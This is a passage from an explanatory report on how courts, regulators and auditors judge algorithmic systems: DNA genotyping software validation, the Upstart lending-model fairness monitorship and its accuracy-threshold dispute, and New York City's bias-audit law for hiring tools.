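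Jin and colleagues examined how little a laboratory could do and still meet the standard. They took five reports on STRmix, dated 2016 to 2024, from a public repository. Two came from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and the Maryland State Police. The researchers extracted every requirement containing the word "shall" that applied to internal validation, gave it the most permissive reading wherever it was ambiguous, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five reports passed. The researchers then worked out the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet, labelled passages in the reports by theme, and compared those passages with the aims. Finally, they identified the wording in the standard that had allowed each gap.

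They concluded that the standard aims to have laboratories set limits on the software's use, but that none of the five reports set a limit based on sample type. None called any result unacceptable. The Maryland laboratory found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the program had performed "as expected", though it had not stated beforehand what it expected. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could well disagree about whether those rates are tolerable. One New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". Some laboratories decided to treat weak LRs, such as those between 0.001 and 1,000, as inconclusive. That protects people whose LR falls in that range, but an innocent person who shares many alleles with a real contributor can get a much higher LR.

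The standard's wording allows this. It defines validation by reference to "predetermined specifications" but does not require a laboratory to write any down, and it mentions "limitations" without defining them. A laboratory must "consider" the effect of entering the wrong number of contributors. It can do so by changing the number and seeing whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls, without measuring how many more errors result. The Palm Beach County and Maryland laboratories tested sensitivity and specificity using the true number of contributors, which no analyst knows in a real case. New York's laboratory claimed in its 2021 report that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct certain false results, but it had not tested this.

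The amount of testing also varied widely. To measure sensitivity and specificity, Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures and New York, in 2021, used 40. To measure precision, Maryland used one four-person mixture and New York used eight mixtures of two to five people. All five studies tested accuracy only on samples from a single person, the easiest kind, although the standard also considers simple two-person mixtures suitable. Laboratories must perform "sufficient" studies, but none explained why its amount of testing was sufficient. The reports often left out details an outsider would need to check the work, such as the range of mixture proportions.

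The study's five reports may not be typical of the roughly 90 US laboratories that use STRmix. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance with it. An accreditor might read the requirements more strictly than the researchers chose to. Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, two of the study's authors, often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. But the quotations from the standard are easy to check, and they support the main point. The reports resemble one another partly because laboratories used a template from the STRmix developers, which gives the developers some influence over audits of their own software.

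The standards board justified this flexibility in an annex to the standard, which says that approaches, data and protocols will vary between laboratories. Jin and colleagues accept much of this. They want each laboratory to state its own pass mark, in a form that a test could contradict, rather than have the board impose one on all of them. They also want each laboratory to list the samples it intends to analyse, and defence lawyers to help write the standard as a counterweight to laboratories that prefer flexibility.

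Some criticism came earlier, while the standard was still a draft. In the AAFS Standards Board's *Approval of ASB 018* (2018), a record of comments, one commenter objected that the standard would not apply retroactively to laboratories that had already validated their software. The final text only advises those laboratories to review their work. The board's *ANSI/ASB Standard 018* (2020) page lists this first edition as the published one. The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods has drafted its own minimum requirements in an *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*.

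### Daubert, Frye and whose agreement counts

The rules on scientific evidence apply to DNA evidence at trial, but they did not apply to COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* because that case concerned sentencing. American courts use two main tests for admitting such evidence. The older one comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court refused to admit an early lie detector test because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. New York still uses this test, and California uses a close variant.

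Federal courts and many states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court required judges to assess reliability themselves. They consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has gone through peer review, what its error rate is, whether standards control its operation, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Neither test sets a maximum error rate.

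Whether a method has "general acceptance" depends on whose opinions the court counts. According to STRmix's news page, a California ruling defined the term as "a consensus drawn from a typical cross-section" of qualified scientists. In 2020 New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should have held a hearing before admitting results from FST, a program the city's medical examiner had built for its own use. The court found that approval from people with a professional interest in the program was not enough to show general acceptance. Two years later, in *People v. Wakefield*, the same court upheld the use of TrueAllele, although its developer, Mark Perlin, had co-written many of the supporting studies. Few people outside the field have the data or the motive to run such studies, so a court that excluded everyone with an interest might have hardly any scientists left to consult.

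In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania admitted TrueAllele results in a gun possession case, finding that the "forensic science and legal communities" accepted the program. Counting lawyers' acceptance as well as scientists' is somewhat circular, since the legal community's acceptance consists largely of earlier rulings that admitted the evidence. Developers encourage the same reasoning. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026) presents the program's record in court as a foundation for its reliability.

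### When compliance helps and when the range decides

The judge in *Anderson* also found that TrueAllele complied with ASB 018 and the working group's guidelines, and wrote that "this factor weighs in favor of admissibility". Jin and colleagues' findings make compliance a weak reason to admit the evidence, because a laboratory can comply without ever deciding what would count as failure. But their five reports concerned STRmix, so they are not evidence that the testing in Anderson's case was poor.

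Other judges have compared the sample in front of them with the samples the laboratory had tested. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), a federal court in California excluded a STRmix result from a gun. The analyst had estimated that the sample had five contributors, and the validation had not covered six or more. Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping Trial* calls the estimate a "judgment call" that the limits of the validation may have influenced. Krane, testifying for the defence, gave the court good reason to think that there were at least six contributors. The case exposes a weakness, because whether a sample falls within the validated range depends on the number of contributors, and the analyst who wants to use the software estimates that number.

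In *United States v. Johnston* (2025), the DNA came from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. According to *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a case page from the national association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), a federal court in New York held a two-day hearing and excluded the results as unreliable. The court cited gaps in that laboratory's capability, the government's failure to give it necessary facts, and the unusual difficulty of the sample. It also ruled the results irrelevant, because nobody disputed that Johnston's DNA was on his own comforter. The government appealed, and The Legal Aid Society (2025) and two associations of defence lawyers filed a brief supporting Johnston in December 2025.

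These rulings use the validation study as a limit on what the prosecution can present, which is close to what Jin and colleagues think the standard's writers intended. Applying that limit is fairly demanding for a judge, who may have to infer it from a list of test samples because the laboratory never stated one. Not every court takes this approach. Judge Karen Gopee in New York refused to hold a *Frye* hearing for a defendant who argued in August 2025 that scientists do not accept STRmix for mixtures of potentially five or more people. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a federal court in Minnesota admitted some of the DNA evidence and excluded the rest.

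### The science advisers' limit

In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed a common limit on the use of DNA analysis software. It argued that a forensic method is valid only if appropriate studies have shown how often it gives wrong answers, and that professional experience or wide use cannot replace them. PCAST considered probabilistic genotyping a major improvement on older ways of reading complex mixtures, but found enough published evidence only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA. For harder mixtures, it wanted more studies, including some by scientists with no connection to the developers.

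Prosecutors and forensic scientists objected strongly. The National District Attorneys Association called the report scientifically irresponsible and argued that courts, not advisers, should decide what evidence to admit. The FBI complained that PCAST had overlooked published research. Attorney General Loretta Lynch declined to adopt its recommendations on admissibility, and in 2021 the Justice Department published a longer rejection, disputing that PCAST's kind of study was the only way to validate a method. The dispute was partly about science and partly about who had authority over the criterion. The advisers had scientific standing but no power over any court or laboratory.

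The STRmix developers responded in 2018 by publishing, with staff from 31 laboratories, results from 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. The study went well beyond PCAST's range but lacked the independence PCAST had asked for.

Courts have treated the limit as advice. According to a STRmix announcement, one federal judge in New York set PCAST's concerns aside because they applied to mixtures of three or more people and the case involved two. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge's decision to exclude a STRmix result from a three-person sample. The program had attributed only about 7 per cent of the DNA to the defendant, far below PCAST's 20 per cent. The appeals court found that scientists had tested STRmix, published on it and widely accepted it.

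### Access to the source code

Validation studies test a program without examining its source code, which defendants have sometimes asked to see. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered such a request from Corey Pickett, who had been charged with murder partly on the basis of a TrueAllele result. Cybergenetics regarded the code as a trade secret and argued that validation studies were the proper test of reliability. It also said that the code ran to about 170,000 lines and would take a reviewer years to read. The court held that Pickett's experts could examine the code, under an order protecting its secrecy, before the trial judge decided whether to admit the evidence.

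Past errors supported his argument. In 2015 the authorities in Queensland, Australia, disclosed that a coding mistake in STRmix had affected results in 60 cases. In New York, a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the city laboratory to let the defence examine the code of FST. Adams, who later co-wrote the study of ASB 018, found a function in it that discarded some data and was not mentioned in the published method. Ordinary validation can miss such faults if the test samples never trigger them, but reading the code cannot replace testing, because correctly written code can still implement a poor statistical model. New York's highest court, however, held in *Wakefield* that withholding the TrueAllele code had not violated the defendant's right to confront the witnesses against him.

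### Proposed Rule 707

In November 2024, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024), an advisory committee of judges and lawyers backed drafting a federal rule on the admissibility of "machine-generated evidence", which could include a program's conclusions about DNA. The resulting proposal, Rule 707, would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements for expert witnesses to machine output that a party presents without an expert. The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and the U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 comments.

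Judge Jesse Furman (2026), the committee's chair, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the comments were mixed. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that prosecutors already present AI output without experts. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require an expert except in exceptional circumstances, when other proof, such as convincing validation tests, might be enough. It then decided to wait for technical experts to examine the new version before publishing it for comment.

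The rule would change little for most DNA evidence, because an analyst normally testifies and Rule 702 already applies. The draft's explanatory note could matter more, because it suggests that judges ask whether the system has been validated in circumstances similar to the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the opposing side can get access, for example through a research licence. These questions cover much of what was in dispute in *Ortiz*, PCAST and *Pickett*. The note also refers to a "low rate of error" without giving a figure, so each judge would still decide what rate is low enough.

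The committee that oversees all the federal rules agreed in June 2026 to hold back the proposal, and the advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that more than three years would pass before any version could take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

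## Lending: an outside monitor and a lender disagree about a fairer model

American lending law has never specified how much accuracy a lender must give up to use a fairer model, just as American courts admit DNA evidence without a general rule on how much error is too much. From 2020 to 2024 a law firm conducted an unusually open audit of the AI model used by Upstart, an online lending platform. The firm and Upstart agreed on how to measure accuracy, but not on how much of it, if any, Upstart should give up to approve more black applicants. With no legal standard to settle the disagreement, the audit ended in stalemate. Two years later the main federal regulator withdrew the legal rule that had given rise to the question.

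### Disparate impact in credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Fair Housing Act does much the same for home loans. Both laws forbid intentional discrimination, such as giving a model the applicant's race. For nearly fifty years federal regulators also read ECOA as forbidding disparate impact, in which a neutral practice has unequal effects that the lender cannot justify. The doctrine comes from employment law. The Supreme Court established it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and plaintiffs now use it in lawsuits over hiring software.

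A disparate impact claim has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a practice, such as the use of a credit model, disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

A model that predicts default reasonably well will usually satisfy the business-need step, so the outcome of a case can depend on the alternative. Official wordings differ on how good the alternative has to be. Under the commentary on Regulation B, the federal rules that implement ECOA, the test was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means. In a 1989 employment case, the Supreme Court required an alternative to be "equally effective". A 2009 manual for bank examiners used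 the looser phrase "approximately equally effective", and in 2013 the federal housing department declined to adopt the "equally effective" test for home loans. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, Relman Colfax (2022) reviewed these wordings and found that no agency or court had set a concrete threshold.

### The agreement to test Upstart's model

Upstart launched its platform in 2014. Banks and investors supply the money, and Upstart's machine-learning model predicts which applicants will repay, using unconventional data such as where they went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), a campaign group, reported that people who had attended historically black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for loans than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but it switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission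 test scores to grouping them by graduates' income, and adjusted the income figures so that minority-serving colleges matched the others on average.

SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights law organisation, then negotiated an audit with Upstart. LDF's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. Upstart would supply the data and pay up to $1.75 million, whatever the monitor found. The monitor would choose the tests after consulting the parties. It hired Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and an expert on measuring discrimination, Bernard Siskin of the consultancy BLDS.

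Under the agreement, the monitor was to check whether the model had an adverse impact on any protected group and, if it did, look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness". The agreement did not define predictiveness. An alternative might maintain it by scoring exactly as well as the current model, by scoring within some margin of it, or by earning investors as much money. The monitor also had to consider Upstart's legitimate business needs, but the agreement gave no number for these either. The loose wording may have made it easier for three organisations with different interests to sign, but it postponed their disagreement.

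### What the monitor found

The monitor published four reports. Relman Colfax (2021) covered the legal background and the history of the dispute. Reports in November 2021 and September 2022 presented the test results, and the last, in March 2024, explained why the parties had failed to agree.

One set of tests looked for close proxies, which are variables that improve predictions solely or largely because they correlate with a protected characteristic. Using a close proxy counts as intentional discrimination. The monitor found none for race, national origin or sex. Some variables could reveal whether an applicant was 62 or older, but their predictive value did not seem to come mainly from age. Upstart agreed to cap more of these variables, just as a lender might treat every credit history over ten years as equally long. The tests examined variables one at a time, but a machine-learning model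 can combine several harmless variables into something that tracks race. The monitor had no way to check for such combinations.

The monitor also compared approval rates using the impact ratio, which divides each group's approval rate by that of white applicants. It had to estimate applicants' race, and it set the pass mark at 0.90, stricter than the four-fifths rule. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and still below it in early 2022, while the ratio for every other group tested stayed above it. The actual figure for Black applicants is not public because the agreement barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific results. The monitor stressed that a low ratio was common in credit models and did not by itself prove a violation.

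The monitor also found some disparities in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were below its threshold for pricing and it judged them too small to pursue. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024), a joint press release with Upstart and LDF, nevertheless stated that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

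The low approval ratio for black applicants led the monitor's team to search for alternative models. The team removed different combinations of variables from Upstart's model, adjusted its settings, retrained it, and measured accuracy and disparities each time. It ruled out versions that created serious new disparities for another group, then concentrated on two candidates, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

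| Change from Upstart's current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models would have approved more black applicants. Model 4 would have raised every group's impact ratio to at least 0.90, which Model 2 apparently would not. The monitor concluded that Model 2 would probably have been a viable alternative, but that Model 4 had lost too much accuracy. Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended that the company apply the same method to future versions instead of asking it to adopt Model 2.

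### How much accuracy counts as the same

Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score that covers both defaults and early repayments, since investors earn less interest when borrowers repay early. The monitor accepted this metric, so the dispute was about the pass mark.

To calculate the score, Upstart divides past loans into equal parts called folds. It trains the model on all the folds but one, tests it on the fold left out, and repeats this until it has tested the model on each fold. The score is the average of the test results.

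The monitor estimated a standard error of 10 points from how much the score varied between folds. This means that the average on another set of similar loans would have about a 68 per cent chance of falling within 10 points of the reported one. Upstart had been willing to use a model whose error might turn out 10 points higher than expected, so the monitor argued that Upstart should also accept a fairer model whose average error was up to 10 points higher.

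Upstart instead tests both models on the same folds, subtracts one model's score from the other's on each fold, and checks whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. This method is more sensitive because the subtraction removes effects that both models share, such as the higher errors on a fold full of unpredictable borrowers.

An invented example with five folds shows how the two methods can lead to opposite verdicts.

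| | Current model | Fairer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on fold 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| Error on fold 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| Error on fold 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| Error on fold 4 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| Error on fold 5 | 530 | 536 | 6 |
| Average error | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| Standard error of the average | 10 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| White applicants approved | 50% | 50% | |
| Black applicants approved | 42% | 44% | |
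| Impact ratio | 0.84 | 0.88 | |

The current model's 68 per cent interval runs from 490 to 510, and the fairer model's from about 495 to 515. Under the monitor's method, the fairer model qualifies because its average, 505, lies inside the current model's interval. By that method the lender should adopt it, which would mean approving 200 more of every 10,000 black applicants. Under Upstart's method, the fairer model is worse by 5 points, give or take 0.3. Such a consistent gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the lender may keep its current model.

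Upstart's calculation shows that the fairer model is less accurate, but not whether a 5-point loss matters to the business. The monitor's interval was an attempt to answer that question, and it is a rather awkward tool for the job. It narrows as the lender tests on more data, although a 5-point loss costs the lender the same either way. Upstart used at least 15 folds, which would have cut the real interval from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would have qualified by only 0.2 points. (The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow, because results from repeated splits of the same loans are not independent.)

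The monitor also argued that a lender cannot plausibly object to a drop in accuracy if it ignores equal drops elsewhere. Some lenders, for example, let a model deteriorate by 5 per cent before they rebuild it. But Upstart typically required a gain of only 1 point to update its model, which suggests that it did care about differences the size of Model 2's.

A more basic problem with Upstart's position is that developers tune the current model to score as well as possible on the chosen metric, so a fairer alternative will often score slightly worse. A lender that requires the alternative to score equally well may never adopt one. Relman Colfax (2024) warned in its final report that testing under such a rule "risks simply becoming window-dressing".

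### Evidence on whether the loss mattered

The monitor did collect some direct evidence. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans from before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher. The monitor divided the 2019 loans into five parts, and the fairer model did better on two of them. This suggests that small differences seen during development can fade once the economy and the applicants change. However, the monitor had used later loans, including those from 2019, to choose which variables to remove, which may have helped the fairer model.

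The estimated 3.6 per cent fall in profit under Model 2 supports Upstart's position. But the estimate assumes that the current model's predictions were exactly right, and the monitor found that the model overestimated defaults. The current model also rejected many of the people a fairer model would approve. They never got a loan, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

Upstart disputes that it turned down a fairer outcome. In the joint release, Nat Hoopes, its head of government and regulatory affairs, said its measures "achieve the same fairness objectives as those recommended by the Monitor". Upstart had developed its own technique, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities and feeds corrections back to the first. The monitor did not verify how well the technique worked. Upstart planned to use it against disparate impact only when the ratio fell below 0.80,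 citing operating costs, while the monitor wanted it used below 0.90.

Hoopes gave a fuller defence in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* He saw no sign that banking regulators would accept worse predictions of default, and recalled the subprime mortgage crisis, when lenders stopped caring whether borrowers could repay. This is a weak objection to Model 2, because the monitor had found that it predicted default essentially as well as the current model. Upstart's dependence on outside money is a better argument, since banks and investors can go elsewhere if their loans earn less than they expected. Stephen Hayes, who led Relman Colfax's team, replied that a lender that thinks half a percentage point on a test score separates profit from loss is "probably kidding" itself.

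The two sides also used different comparisons. In a letter to a federal bank regulator, Hoopes wrote that in 2023 Upstart's model approved 116 per cent more black applicants than a traditional model would have. That is a large benefit if the figure is right. But the less discriminatory alternative test compares a model with the best available substitute, so a lender can improve greatly on older methods and still fail it.

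### What the monitor could compel

The agreement gave the monitor the final say over its reports and required Upstart to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. But the monitor could not impose penalties, and the parties had promised not to go to court to enforce these terms. If Upstart refused a recommendation, LDF and SBPC could end the agreement and regain the right to sue the company for discrimination, which they had given up while the agreement was in force.

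The main sanction was therefore the threat of a lawsuit, whose strength depended on how a court would define an adequate alternative. The monitor admitted that a court might side with Upstart. When the monitorship ended, LDF and SBPC called on regulators to act and did not announce a lawsuit.

The audit still led Upstart to adopt the 0.90 pass mark for disparities, improve its testing before each model update, and agree to search for alternatives whenever a group fell short. The company also proposed lower rates for applicants from certain neighbourhoods through a special purpose credit programme, which ECOA allows for disadvantaged groups. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to help design the programme.

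The monitor and all the parties asked regulators to explain how lenders should assess and adopt alternatives. Several experts told American Banker that lenders would game any precise metric.

### The federal government withdraws the rule

In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's commentary *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing the doctrine from its Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports. The bureau published the final rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July.

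Regulation B now states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The effects test is another name for disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) quotes the new commentary, which still forbids proxies that a lender designs or applies intending to favour or disfavour a protected group. The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special purpose credit programmes. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission ended its own enforcement of disparate impact in August 2026.

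The change removed much of the justification for the monitor's criterion, because Relman Colfax had defended its interval mainly as a prediction of what a court applying the disparate impact doctrine might well require. Lenders can still calculate impact ratios and compare error scores, but under the new rule ECOA gives them no reason to accept lower profits for a better ratio. Testing for proxies still has a narrower use, because it may provide evidence of intent.

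On 27 May 2026 two companies that sell such testing, SolasAI and BLDS, joined two non-profit organisations in suing the CFPB in Washington. BLDS is the consultancy whose statistician had worked on the Upstart audit. SolasAI alleges that clients have already cut spending on its services, according to Mayer Brown's *CFPB Sued Over Fair Lending Rule Under Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026). It has an obvious interest in saying so, though the claim is plausible. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues.

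The CFPB argues that ECOA's text never mentions effects. The plaintiffs reply that the statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, a phrase they say the Supreme Court linked to effects in *Griggs*. They add that Congress twice rejected attempts to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination. Lower courts have allowed disparate impact claims under ECOA, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on them. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the lower courts to side with the plaintiffs and the Supreme Court to be much less receptive. A court could also strike down the rule over procedural faults, such as the 32-day comment period, without deciding what ECOA means.

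LDF returned to the dispute on 29 October 2026, when it and the National Consumer Law Center filed a second suit, in Massachusetts, representing the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

### States keep the doctrine in use

The CFPB's rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact unchanged, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes. A lender may therefore need one testing policy for mortgages and another for personal loans like Upstart's, and the policy for personal loans may vary by state.

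Massachusetts had acted before the federal rule changed. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI models for disparate impact and had used a variable, based on the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, that penalised black and Hispanic applicants. SBPC had raised a similar concern about Upstart's college data five years earlier. Earnest agreed to test its models, strengthen its internal controls and report regularly to the attorney general, who, unlike Relman Colfax, can sue a company that breaks its promises. Because the case settled, no judge had to decide how much accuracy a lender must give up to make its model fairer.

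Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Lenders are contesting some of these state rules. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If courts accept that argument, they could come to treat the search for a less discriminatory alternative as itself discrimination, because it involves choosing between models partly by how they affect racial groups.

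## Hiring: a city writes the bias measure into law

The Upstart audit stalled partly because no law specified how to judge a fairer model. For hiring software, New York City has specified a measure: since July 2023, it has required employers to publish the impact ratio of the automated tools they use to screen applicants. The city set no minimum ratio, and it left employers to decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Most of the employers that researchers have checked have published nothing.

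### Which tools and which auditors

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening people for jobs or promotions with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers software whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules, so the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

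An employer that gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight therefore needs no audit. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers could use identical software and only one would fall under the law. Tools that search for people who have not yet applied are also exempt.

An auditor counts as independent if it had no part in making, selling or using the tool, and neither works for the employer or the vendor nor has a financial interest in them. The department does not approve or license auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product and collect the data for it, but the employer remains legally responsible.

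Before using the tool, the employer must post the audit's date, the source of its data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, though the rules do not require the employer to offer one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

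### The calculation

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as black women. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 men and 60 women. The selection rates are 40 per cent and 30 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75.

A ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines on employee selection. The tool would have passed if it had advanced four more women, 64 in total, because the ratio would then have been exactly 0.80. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

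New York's department modelled its calculation on the same guidelines but left out the 0.80 threshold. An employer can post a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. According to the department's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a low ratio could lead to a lawsuit under them.

The rules include an example audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The group contains 12 women, and one more high score among them would have raised the ratio to 0.44. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which avoids some unreliable figures but also makes any bias against the smallest minorities harder to see.

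If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Employers seldom set their own cutoff at the median, so the published ratio can be far from the ratio for the people they pick. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00, which means the two groups have equal rates. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores.

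### What the ratio leaves out

The required calculation leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, all familiar grounds of discrimination in hiring. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the omission partly to industry lobbying while the city was writing the law.

The calculation also has no reference answer, so the auditor does not have to check whether the people a tool selects turn out to be good at the job, or whether those it rejects would have been. With enough applicants, a tool that picked names at random would score close to 1.00. A high ratio can also hide unequal errors. The invented hiring tool that two auditors judged differently had a ratio of 0.90, although it was twice as likely to reject qualified people from one group as from the other.

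### What employers published

About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators working with Wright and colleagues acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, a situation they call "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or might have commissioned an audit and withheld the results to avoid legal trouble. Outsiders, including rejected applicants, cannot tell which of these is true.

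Nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.80. Wright and colleagues suggest this may be because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and those with poor results have the most reason to decide that it doesn't.

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union and the rest at universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because the city keeps no central collection. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This is compatible with the students' finding, because an audit covering every category contains 23 ratios and just one of them might be low. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

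Missing data make even the published figures doubtful. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Upstart's monitor had estimated such missing data, but the city does not let auditors do so. Suppose the tool that advanced 80 men and 60 women had also screened 50 people of unknown sex, all of them women. The women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 24 per cent (60/250), if the tool rejected all 50, to 44 per cent (110/250), if it advanced them all. The ratio of their rate to the men's would range from 0.60 to 1.10.

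Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. This is a worst case, because it assumes everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. When they assumed that these people resembled the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

### What auditors and vendors still decide

The formula is fixed, but the data that go into it can vary. An employer may rely on an audit of data pooled from many companies if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The vendor often assembles this pool. Someone reading the audit on an employer's website then cannot tell how much of the data came from that employer, or what thresholds the various companies had set.

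The auditor may use test data if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit. The department has not defined that term or set requirements for test data. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which would produce ratios near 1.00 however biased the tool was.

Auditors also disagreed about the formula. Under the city's definition, no ratio can exceed 1.00, because every group is compared with the most selected one. Yet 54 per cent of the audits reported a ratio above 1.00, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the basis for comparison. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules largely let auditors decide what access to the system they need, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

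Some auditors have used this freedom to ask for more than the city does. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes how the audit firm BABL AI turned the law into 14 criteria. Eight concern the calculation. For example, they require the company to define a favourable outcome, and the auditor then considers whether interviews or job offers are the better basis for the selection rate. The other six go beyond the text of the law. Three require someone at the company to be responsible for the risk of bias and to have carried out that responsibility, and three require the company to have assessed the tool's risks.

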